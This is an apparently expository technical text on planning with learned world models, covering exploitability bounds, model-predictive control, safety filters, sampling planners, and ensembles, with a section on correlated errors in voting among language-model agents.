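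Considering only good policies does not help, because the result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best achievable reward. But some of the reversals may be tiny. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore introduces a tolerance, ε, and counts a reversal only if the two policies differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, no such reversal exists as long as the effective horizon is at most

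H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The model error δ is the largest difference between the model's probability for any outcome and the true probability, over all states and actions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps.

A small example shows where the 11 comes from. A robot earns 1 point for each step it stays on a platform and nothing once it falls off, because it cannot climb back. Leaning left is safe and leaning right carries a 1% risk of falling at each step, but the model swaps the two risks. With an effective horizon of 11, always leaning left is worth 11 points and always leaning right is worth 10. A planner that relies on the model always leans right and so loses 1 point, which is exactly the tolerance. With an effective horizon of 101, the same 1% error would lose it 50.5 of the 101 points.

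To keep the loss within 1 point at that longer horizon, the model error has to fall to 0.0001, which gives H = (2 + 200)/2, or 101. A hundredfold gain in accuracy therefore lengthens the horizon only about ninefold, partly because the tolerance stays at 1 point while the total at stake rises from 11 points to 101. If the designer instead accepts losing one-eleventh of the total, the same underlying bound allows a horizon of 1,001 steps at an error of 0.0001.

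Dreamer 4 uses a γ of 0.997, so its effective horizon is about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play. With a tolerance of 1, a guarantee under the formula would require a model error below about 0.000009 for every possible situation and action, which nobody could verify for Minecraft.

The theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions, and they assume the agent can observe the full state, which most robots cannot. The error δ is a worst case, so a single badly modelled action in one obscure state can shrink the safe horizon to a few steps, even if the agent never goes there. The unavoidability result counts reversals of any size and does not show how likely an optimiser is to find one. It also does not apply to a short list of fixed policies, although there is no known general condition for when such a list is safe. The results rule out a general guarantee of safety for imperfect models,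 but they do not predict how often a particular robot will fail.

### Accurate predictions and failed plans

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *stable-worldmodel*, tested how several world models cope with plans and scenes outside their training data. They used a simulated version of the task with the T-shaped block and trained every system on the same recordings of an expert. In ordinary conditions, a planner using LeWM, a model that predicts latent states, succeeded in 94% of 50 trials, compared with 75% for a policy that imitated the expert. Planning with a learned model did not always beat imitation, however. On a second task, moving cubes in three dimensions, the imitating policy succeeded 84% of the time and LeWM 72%.

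Another method, TD-MPC2, succeeded in only 12% of the trials with the block and 4% of those with the cubes. It performs well on other tasks when it can collect new data as it learns, so Maes and colleagues suspect that it did poorly here because it had only fixed recordings to learn from. A plot of the latent states supports this explanation. The expert's movements stay within the region that the recordings cover, while TD-MPC2's actions soon leave it and enter areas where the model had no data to support its predictions.

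Maes and colleagues then changed the appearance or shape of objects in the scene. These trials took their starting positions and goals from random movements instead of the expert's, and that change alone lowered LeWM's success rate to 50.8%.

| Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
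| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |

Changing the background colour hurt LeWM and PLDM more than changing the block's shape, even though, of the two, only shape affects how the block moves. LeWM performed better with green backgrounds than with most other colours, probably because the target in the original scene is green. This suggests that LeWM had learned to rely on colour contrasts that happened to hold in its training data.

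The planner may have made the failures worse. It scored 9,000 candidate action sequences for each plan, which gave it many chances to find errors in the learned model. It then executed all 25 steps of the plan before observing the scene again, and each trial lasted at most 50 steps, so it could replan only once. More frequent replanning might have prevented some failures, though not those in which the encoder represented the scene incorrectly every time.

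A model's prediction error can be a poor guide to whether a plan will succeed. Maes and colleagues compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans, with 256 trials in each of four increasingly unfamiliar settings. Average error rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped. A threshold on prediction error would therefore have let through many failures or rejected many successes. The reversed rankings help explain this overlap, because a small error on one option can change the planner's choice, while a large error that affects every option equally does not. A better test of a world model is how often an agent succeeds when planning with it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes a benchmark, World-in-World, that ranks models this way.

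## Model-predictive control, or short plans revised at every step

The planner that Maes and colleagues tested carried out 25 steps before it observed the scene again. Model-predictive control (MPC) shortens that interval. The controller observes the current state, uses its model to find the best short sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new observation. Engineers can write the model by hand or train a neural network to learn it.

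Each round solves an optimisation problem. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, write it in roughly this form:

minimise Σ C(x_k, u_k) + F(x_K), summing over k = 0 to K − 1

subject to x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), with x_0 the observed state, and limits on every x_k and u_k

Here x_k is the predicted state after k steps, u_k is the action at that step, and f is the model. C is the cost of one step, such as the distance from a target, and is equivalent to a reward with its sign reversed. F is the terminal cost, which stands for everything that happens after step K. The limits describe what the machine can do, such as a motor's maximum power, and where it must not go.

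This problem is much smaller than a game tree. The model usually predicts a single outcome for each sequence of actions, so the plan does not branch over an opponent's replies or chance events. The controller relies on its next observation to reveal whatever the model missed.

### What replanning corrects

Suppose a cart on a straight track starts at position 5 and should reach 0. Each action u lies between −1 and 1, and the model predicts that the cart's next position is x′ = x + u, but a steady wind also pushes the cart by 0.2 at every step. A ten-step plan made at the start has five actions of −1 followed by five actions of 0.

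| Step | Position with the fixed plan | Position with replanning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The two carts move identically for five steps. The fixed plan then stops pushing because it predicted that the cart would have arrived by now, and the wind carries the cart back to 2.0. The replanning controller measures the cart's position as 1.0 and moves it by another −1. Replanning leaves only the most recent step of wind uncorrected, whereas the fixed plan lets all ten steps add up.

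That last 0.2 never goes away because the controller keeps using the wrong model. When the cart is at 0.2, the controller orders a move of −0.2 and predicts that the cart will reach 0, but the cart ends up at 0.2 again. A controller that also learned from the gap between prediction and observation could add the wind to its model and stop the cart at 0. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes several controllers that learn a model of the disturbance in this way and plan with it.

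Feedback can't help if the agent can't recover from its first error. Suppose the cart starts at 1, the wind blows the other way, at −0.2 per step, and there is a drop just past the target, at positions below −0.1. The controller orders a move of −1 and predicts that the cart will stop at 0. The cart instead goes over the edge, to −0.2, and the next observation comes too late.

This happened to a real drone in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023). One MPC controller followed a precomputed trajectory that used all the thrust the motors could deliver. The drone's real behaviour differed from the model, so it left the trajectory, and with no spare thrust for corrections it crashed immediately after launch.

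### Keeping a margin and a way out

*Tube MPC* reserves room for errors in advance. The controller plans for an imaginary cart that no wind disturbs, while a simple rule steers the real cart back towards the imaginary one. If the wind can push the cart by up to 0.2 in either direction and the rule cancels the whole gap at each step, the real cart always stays within 0.2 of the imaginary one. This band around the plan is the *tube*.

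The controller then tightens its limits by the width of the tube. The drop begins below −0.1, so the imaginary cart must stay at 0.1 or above. Its planned moves must stay between −0.8 and 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for corrections. The cart starts at 1, so the first planned move is −0.8, and the real cart lands between 0 and 0.4. The imaginary cart then settles at 0.1, and the real cart stays between −0.1 and 0.3 and never crosses the edge. The tighter limits add one step and leave the cart 0.1 from its target on average.

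The guarantee holds only if the bound on the disturbance is right, and a cautious bound leaves the plan less room to move the cart. If the wind could push by as much as 1, corrections would need the cart's entire range of movement and the plan could not move it at all. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* describes worst-case methods for walking robots as potentially too conservative and computationally demanding to run in real time.

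A *predictive safety filter* applies the same idea to a policy that someone else has trained. Unlike an emergency stop, which usually activates only at a sign of danger, the filter checks every action in advance. It uses a model to look for a backup plan that starts with the policy's proposed action, respects all the limits, and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as standing still. If the filter finds one, the action goes ahead. If not, the filter substitutes the closest action for which it can find a backup plan. If it can't find a plan for any action, it follows the rest of the previous step's backup plan.

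For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second might be 50 metres from a stationary lorry. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop, and its policy chooses an action every half second. If the policy proposes holding its speed, the car will cover 10 metres and have just enough room left to stop, so the filter allows it. If the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car will reach 21 metres a second with 39.75 metres left, but it would need 44.1 metres to stop. The filter makes the car hold its speed instead, and half a second later the filter allows only full braking.

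On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 4 metres per second squared and need 50 metres to stop, so the filter would have allowed a collision. A filter that assumed the weaker brakes would have applied full braking immediately. Safety filters therefore need the same kind of margin as tube MPC. That margin is hard to determine for a world model learned from camera images, because nobody can bound the model's error in every situation.

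### Finding a good plan without building a tree

When the model and the costs are smooth, a solver can follow their slopes to improve a plan gradually. Many tasks are not smooth. In drone racing, for example, the cost changes abruptly when the drone passes through a gate. *Sampling planners* don't need slopes because they try many random action sequences in the model.

The *cross-entropy method* starts with a bell-shaped distribution over each action in the plan. It draws a batch of action sequences, predicts where each will lead, and keeps the best few. It then centres each distribution on their average, matches its width to their spread, and draws the next batch from the updated distributions. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, usually draw 100 sequences, keep the best ten, and repeat this three times. For the cart at 5, the best sequences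 in the first batch would begin with strong moves to the left, so later batches would concentrate around those moves.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) uses every sequence but gives the better ones more weight. If sequence m has predicted cost J_m, its weight is

w_m = exp(−J_m/λ) / Σ exp(−J_i/λ)

and the new plan is the weighted average of all the sequences. With three sequences costing 1, 2 and 3 and λ at 1, the best one receives 67% of the weight. With λ at 0.5 it receives 87%. The planner carries out the first action and uses the rest of the plan as the centre of its next batch, so each round improves on the last one.

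In simulation, Zhao and colleagues sampled 8,192 sequences of 20 steps, which cover 0.6 seconds of flight. A tree that allowed only ten settings for each of the drone's four rotors would contain 10⁸⁰ such sequences. A desktop graphics card computed each plan in about 0.4 milliseconds. The computer on the real drone took about 6.7 milliseconds, and to make 50 plans a second reliably, they had to cut the number of samples to 2,048. The drone's typical error in following a set trajectory was then 46 centimetres, compared with 36 using a conventional solver. They attribute the larger error to the smaller number of samples.

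Recent work cited in *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) shows that sampling can work for walking robots, which engineers long assumed had too many joints for it. In *Reference-Free Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* (2025), a sampling planner running on a desktop computer made 50 plans a second for a real four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. A simpler controller on the robot followed the planner's instructions 12,000 times a second.

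Sampling planners give weaker guarantees than tube MPC. Zhao and colleagues penalise plans that break the drone's limits but don't rule them out. The planner can also miss a narrow safe route if none of its samples follows it. Averaging good plans can produce a bad one. If half of them pass a tree on the left and half on the right, their average flies into the tree. Like any optimiser, the planner can also favour plans that score well only because the model is wrong.

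### A value function for the rest of the future

A commuter who planned only two minutes ahead could choose between nearby streets, but the plan would end before the drawbridge. The terminal cost F can account for what comes after the plan ends if it includes a learned value function. In the earlier example, the value function would contribute −14 to a plan that ended at the start of the bridge route and −16 to one that ended at the start of the ring road, so the two-minute plan would take the bridge into account without simulating it.

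Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, built a widely used agent on this idea. From a latent state z, its networks predict the next latent state, the reward R, and the total future reward Q that follows from a given state and action. The planner uses MPPI to look for the actions a that maximise

Σ γᵏ R(z_k, a_k) + γᴷ Q(z_K, a_K), summing over k = 0 to K − 1

TD-MPC2 also trains a policy to choose actions with high Q-values. The policy contributes some of the candidate sequences, so the planner does not depend on random samples alone. The agent learns from a growing log of its own experience.

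Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, from making a dog run to picking up household objects. Overall, it learned faster and performed better than DreamerV3 and a leading model-free method, using the same settings for every task. They measured average performance and did not test it under unfamiliar conditions or against adversaries. They also warn that giving a learned model unrestricted control of a physical robot without further safety checks could cause catastrophic failures.

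The value function can be wrong. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) finds that TD-MPC2 persistently overestimates values, and that the problem gets worse in tasks with many joints, such as making a humanoid run. One cause is that the planner chooses the actions that go into the log, while Q estimates the return of the policy, which may choose actions that the log hardly covers.

*Dream-MPC* found errors in the opposite direction when it compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with those of a stronger agent on the running dog. A version trained without its planner predicted almost the same low value for every episode, apparently because its training data lacked the better ones. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026) lists four newer designs meant to bring the policy and the planner closer together, for example by training the policy to imitate the planner. The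 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest agents of its kind but lists its robustness and its reliability in deployment as open problems.

### Targets beyond the end of the plan

Many robot planners have no value function, so they choose the actions whose predicted outcome looks most like a given picture of the goal. Alrasheed and colleagues measured how far ahead this works, using simulated arms that open drawers, press buttons and move objects. They trained world models on top of five existing video and image encoders, then varied the length of the planner's rollouts and the *lookahead*, the number of steps between the current state and the target.

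They first took states from successful expert demonstrations and compared the expert's next actions with 100 random sequences. They called a model reliable at a given lookahead if, on average, at most ten of the random sequences scored better than the expert's. With a five-step rollout, the models were reliable for targets five to ten steps away, but the tasks took the expert 16 to 53 steps. Neither making the predictor 81 times larger nor training on rollouts of more than five steps extended this range.

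A test with a perfect model explains why. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned world model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly, and measured distance by the true positions of the gripper and objects. Over 16 tasks, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead. When the target was twenty steps ahead and the rollout still covered only five, it succeeded in 41%. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% at that distance, so better predictions would have made almost no difference.

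The problem is using distance as a score. To open a drawer, the gripper may first have to move around to the handle, which can take it further from its final position. Short rollouts also end about equally far from a distant target, which makes good and bad plans hard to tell apart. In one test on closing a drawer, with the target twenty steps away, about three-quarters of the random sequences scored better than the expert's when the rollout was shorter than twenty steps, but none did when it covered all twenty.

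Alrasheed and colleagues then ran 320 episodes in each setting, in which the planner used a learned model to control the simulated arm. In every setting but the last, the target was a picture of the completed task.

| Rollout | Observations | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | First one only | Completed task | 23% |
| 5 steps | Every step | Completed task | 30% |
| 30 steps | First one only | Completed task | 36% |
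| 30 steps, fewer candidates | Every step | Completed task | 47% |
| 30 steps | Every step | Completed task | 52% |
| 5 steps | Every step | Expert subgoal 5 steps ahead | 76% |

Replanning from fresh observations, the central idea of MPC, added only 7 percentage points with a five-step rollout, but 16 points with a thirty-step one. Fresh observations show the planner its current state, but this helps little if the rollout is too short to show which actions lead toward the goal. The 47% result shows that longer rollouts help even with the same amount of computation, because that planner scored only 17 candidate sequences at a time instead of 100.

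Nearby subgoals helped most, but they came from an expert who had already solved the same episode with the objects in the same places. The 76% therefore shows what the planner can do when something else divides up the task. In another test, the planner had no such subgoals, and the goal picture came from a different episode, so the objects could be in different places. There, the longer rollout raised overall success only from 25% to 32% and lowered it on five of the 16 tasks.

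A world model can also check a policy's suggestions. In DexWAC, Alrasheed and colleagues used a policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into actions. At each step, the policy proposed eight short action sequences and the world model chose among them. Success rose from 65% to 77%, and no task got worse. On variants of familiar tasks, it rose from 25% to 49%. On tasks with new objects or movements, the policy almost always failed with or without the world model, because there were no good proposals to choose from. The selection also used expert subgoals, so a robot could not yet use the method by itself.

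A score that measured progress instead of distance should help too, and a value function like TD-MPC2's might provide one. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test TD-MPC2, but the learned scores they tried did no better than plain distance. *Beyond Policy Alignment* cites experiments in which longer rollouts brought diminishing returns even with a perfect dynamics model. Those agents used their rollouts to train a value function, which may explain why they had less to gain from looking further ahead.

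### Planning on a real robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of planner on real hardware. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on under 62 hours of robot recordings that included failures. The planner uses the cross-entropy method to find an action whose predicted result resembles a goal picture. The robot carries out that action, takes another picture and plans again.

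They tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with a version of Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations, that had been trained further on the same collection of robot recordings.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
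| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

These results are good evidence that MPC with a learned model can work in unfamiliar rooms, but the conditions were favourable. The planner looked only one action ahead, and each action could move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres, because larger movements were rare in the training data. For picking and placing, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well throughout.

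Each action took 16 seconds to plan, so the 18 actions allowed for picking and placing needed nearly five minutes of computing. A planner that used a video-generation model took four minutes per action and never placed an object successfully. Delays this long are workable when the object is a cup resting on a table, but they rule out tasks such as catching a falling cup or driving in traffic.

### Comparisons with learned policies

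A trained policy acts without planning, so it competes with MPC wherever decisions must be made quickly. Song and colleagues compared the two in drone racing. One MPC controller tracked a precomputed trajectory that specified where the drone should be at each moment. The other, *contouring control*, followed a path but set its own speed. They trained their policy entirely in simulation by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by reward. All three used the same simple model of the drone. The table shows how often each completed the course.

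| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 44% | 76% | 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 50% | 85% |

The policy won because of its objective, not because reinforcement learning is a better optimiser. When Song and colleagues trained a policy to track the same trajectory, it tracked less accurately than MPC, and both failed in the more realistic simulator. A policy rewarded for progress through the gates passed them all. It could choose any line that worked, while a tracking controller had to return to a trajectory that the real drone could not fly.

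MPC was also reliable when it flew more slowly. In earlier work that Song and colleagues describe, trajectory tracking succeeded in every flight once the planned trajectory used less than the full thrust, which left some thrust for corrections, as in tube MPC. A lap then took 6.12 seconds, compared with an average of 5.35 for the learned policy.

Zhao and colleagues have since used the gate-progress objective in an MPPI planner, which can handle the objective's abrupt changes. On a small circular course, a real drone finished in 6.56 seconds, close to the 6.33 seconds of a precomputed time-optimal trajectory. They did not fly a learned policy on the same course, so it is unclear whether the new objective also makes the planner as reliable as a learned policy.

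The gap was much smaller in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025), which compared a learned policy with MPC on a model racing car. The team gave MPC the same detailed model that they used to train the policy, and made the two objectives as similar as they could. Over 20 laps each, the policy averaged 5.77 seconds and MPC 5.80, a difference that could be chance. The policy's fastest clean lap was 0.08 seconds quicker, but MPC strayed less than half as far outside the track, measured by distance and time together. This evidence favours MPC when staying on the track matters more than lap time, though it comes from a single 17-metre track.

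Learned policies tend to work better than MPC on machines that are hard to model. *MOBIUS* (2025) describes a two-legged robot whose asymmetrical build makes its motion hard to predict. When the robot was standing still, the MPC controller failed under sudden pushes that changed the robot's speed by about 0.05 metres a second, while a learned policy withstood changes of up to 0.25 metres a second.

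*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, finds the same pattern across many applications. Most studies with a known model report that MPC outperforms reinforcement learning, while some with poor models report the opposite. But the survey adds that the studies favoring reinforcement learning did not use robust MPC techniques, such as tube MPC, so they compared learned policies with a controller that had no protection against model error.

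Engineers can also use MPC only during training. In *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026), an MPC planner guided a simulated humanoid's policy through the training reward, and the finished policy then ran without the planner. It recovered from pushes in every direction tested better than a policy trained without the planner, and it also coped with pushes and added weights on the real robot. Updating the planner more than ten times a second did not improve the policy further.

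## Ensembles that average predictions and measure disagreement

A planner with a single world model has no easy way to detect when that model is wrong about an attractive option. An *ensemble*, which is a set of models trained separately to make the same prediction, can reveal some of these errors. The planner can average the predictions, which reduces the effect of any one model's mistake, and measure how much the models disagree, which is a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

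Two networks trained on the same log will differ, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Engineers can make them differ more by giving each network its own *bootstrap sample*. They draw transitions from the log at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the log. If the log is a notebook of 400 mornings, each sample will contain about 253 different mornings, some of them more than once.

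Training pushes every model towards the recorded outcomes, so the models tend to agree about situations that the log covers well, but nothing makes them agree elsewhere. Suppose the commuter trains three models. They predict 19, 20 and 21 minutes for a familiar route, and 11, 25 and 39 minutes for the farm track. A planner that used only the first model would take the track and get stuck. The average prediction is 20 minutes for the familiar route and 25 for the track, so a planner that uses the average stays on the familiar route. The wide spread is also a warning that the notebook has few records of routes like the track.

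If model m predicts a mean μ_m and a noise variance σ_m², the total variance of the ensemble's prediction is

(1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ̄)²

where M is the number of models and μ̄ is the average of their means. The first term is the average predicted noise, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the spread of the means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. If every model expects driving times to vary by about 4 minutes from day to day, the first term is 16 for both routes. The second is 0.7 for the familiar route and 131 for the track.

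### Planning with five models

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS, the standard method for planning with an ensemble. PETS combines ideas that had existed separately. It trains five networks on bootstrap samples, and each network predicts the next state and how much that state is likely to vary.

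To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS starts 20 simulated copies of the robot, called *particles*, in the current state and assigns each to one of the five networks. At every step, PETS draws the particle's next state at random from that network's prediction. One version keeps each particle with the same network throughout, which separates the two kinds of uncertainty. Predicted noise causes the spread among particles that share a network, and disagreement between the networks causes the differences between the five groups' averages. PETS scores the sequence by its average reward over all the particles. It runs as an MPC controller and uses the cross-entropy method to search for good sequences.

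On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times less experience than one leading model-free method and 125 times less than another. Chua and colleagues also tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them. Five networks that predicted noise generally did best, followed by a single network that predicted noise, five networks that didn't, and a single network that didn't. Predicting noise therefore helped at least as much as having several networks. More elaborate ways of spreading the particles made little difference.

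These results concern learning speed more than robustness. The learning curves show the best reward each run had achieved so far, which hides any bad episodes that came later. The planner uses only the networks' average prediction, so a plan that half the networks predict will earn 100 and the other half predict will earn nothing scores the same as one that they all predict will earn 50. Chua and colleagues add that a network's noise estimate can take arbitrary values in unfamiliar situations, which can disrupt planning.

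### Why shared errors survive averaging

Suppose each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging M models divides the private variance by M but leaves the shared part alone:

variance of the average = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives an equivalent formula for votes. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.6 and five models, the variance is 0.6 + 0.4/5, or 0.68, compared with 0.2 for five independent models. A hundred correlated models only reduce it to 0.604, and adding more can't bring it below 0.6. Five models with this correlation are therefore equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. *Odds Law* (2026) states the general limit: a correlated group is never equivalent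 to more than 1/ρ independent members, or 1.7 here.

Shared errors also make an ensemble's disagreement understate its error. The shared part moves every prediction in the same direction, so disagreement reflects only the private part. In the example, the variance between the models is 0.4 on average, while the error variance of their average is 0.68. If ρ rises to 0.95, the variance between the models falls to 0.05 and the error variance rises to 0.96. The models would then differ from each other by about 0.2, while their average would typically be wrong by about 1. When models learn the same mistake from the same log, the planner cannot detect it by measuring their disagreement.

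### Voting among language-model agents

The same arithmetic applies when several agents vote on an answer. If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, all five are right 33% of the time, exactly four are right 41% of the time, and exactly three 20%, so the majority is right 94% of the time. But if a shared flaw makes all five wrong on the same fifth of the questions, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as one agent.

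This is a case of Condorcet's jury theorem. As *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains, a majority vote between two options becomes more reliable as the group grows if the voters are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent. Language models most obviously violate the independence condition. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates that eight attempts by one model are equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy did not fix this.

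Correlation does not always put a ceiling on accuracy, though. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time on half the questions and always right on the rest. Its average is still 80%, but a majority of five votes is now right only 84% of the time instead of 94%. More votes would still bring accuracy close to 100%, because the right answer is the more likely one on every question. *Odds Law* shows that shared causes permanently keep the error above zero only when they make voters less than 50% likely to be right on some questions. For repeated samples from one model, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that, as samples are added, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

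Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that meets this condition. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. Language-model agents voted on every single move, and the system accepted a move once it was k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p and its errors are independent, the vote picks the right move with probability

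pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

An agent that is wrong 1% of the time would usually fail within a few hundred moves on its own. Requiring a lead of three votes would raise the chance of finishing without an error to about one in three, and a lead of four would raise it to about 99%. The system also discarded answers with warning signs, such as a wrong format, because these answers tend to contain other mistakes, including ones that several agents share. It completed all the moves without an error. This result depends on someone having already divided the task into steps so small that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

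Voting has helped much less on questions that cannot be divided up this way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how sentences relate, such as whether one follows from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. In the main test, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar test with 15 models.

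| Test | Models voting | Majority | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences, main set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| More plausible explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Kohli estimates that nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have scored about 94% on the main set. Part of the gap between that and the actual score may come from the questions. Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree, and a model that departs from the majority view of an ambiguous sentence isn't necessarily wrong. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

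Even when all nine models gave the same answer, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models would almost never have been wrong together. In the legal test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. An agent that acts whenever its ensemble is unanimous would therefore act on many shared mistakes.

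Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

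In the most extreme recent case, from financial trading, *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.96 between separate calls to a language model, which made three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about the same as a single call. Three independent votes would have been right 64.9% of the time.

### Ensembles under attack

An adversary who finds a shared flaw can defeat every member of an ensemble at once. Go programs appear to share such flaws, since the cyclic attack on KataGo sometimes beat other programs without retraining. An ensemble whose members fail in different ways should be harder to attack, and some evidence supports this. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) combined several filters that clean up an agent's observations before they reach its policy.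 The attack changed each observation slightly, in the most harmful direction. In one task, it cut the average reward from 11.93 to 2.90 and raised the collision rate from 1% to 69%. With the combined filters, the reward was 11.49 and the collision rate 2%. In a second task, the filters recovered only about half of the lost reward.

That ensemble combined filters, not policies or world models, and the attack was simple. An attacker who adapts to the defence may do much better. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 versions of one learned attack, and the most effective versions mostly differed from one defence to another. A defence can therefore look strong only because nobody has tuned an attack to it.

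### Disagreement as a brake on a walking robot's training

Engineers can test disagreement more directly on robots, by comparing it with the model's actual errors. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used disagreement to train walking policies from recorded data alone. Their system, RWM-O (later renamed RWM-U), has one recurrent network, which takes the last 32 states and actions as input, and five small output networks, or *heads*, that each predict the next state. The policy trains in rollouts of 100 steps, or two seconds of walking. At each step, the training program multiplies the heads' disagreement by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the reward.

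Li and colleagues varied this weight for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. With λ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high rewards in the world model but failed badly outside it, often colliding with things or failing to walk. With λ at 2 or more, they mostly stood still or made small, useless movements. With λ at 1, they walked. These results are good evidence that disagreement identified at least some of the errors a policy would otherwise exploit, but the useful range of weights was narrow and may differ for another robot.

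They then trained a policy on about an hour of data (some 180,000 transitions) from a real ANYmal D and ran it on the robot. A video shows the robot walking, which is impressive for a policy that was never trained in a physics simulator. But the video cannot show how often the robot falls, and the data came from a controller that could already walk.

Li and colleagues also plotted the heads' disagreement alongside the model's prediction error. They found that both rose over the rollout and concluded that disagreement is a reliable indicator of error.

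### Right order, wrong size

Singh (2026) tested that conclusion in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. He rebuilt the world model and confirmed that it gave exactly the same outputs and training signals as the published code. He then measured his own versions and the trained model that Li and colleagues had released, using 20 separate test sequences from ten 20-second recordings of simulated walking. He did not train any policies.

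On the released model, the rank correlation between disagreement and the true error was 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Part of this correlation arises because both quantities grow along a rollout, so a count of the steps would also correlate with the error. But disagreement did better than the step count at every horizon from 8 steps onwards, and it also did better on Singh's own models when he tested them on recordings they had not trained on.

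The heads' spread was too small at every horizon. If it were a calibrated standard deviation and the errors followed a bell curve, 68% of the errors would be smaller than the spread. At 100 steps, only 4.6% were. To cover 68% of the errors, Singh would have had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps. The released model may have been trained on these recordings, so its errors on new data could be larger.

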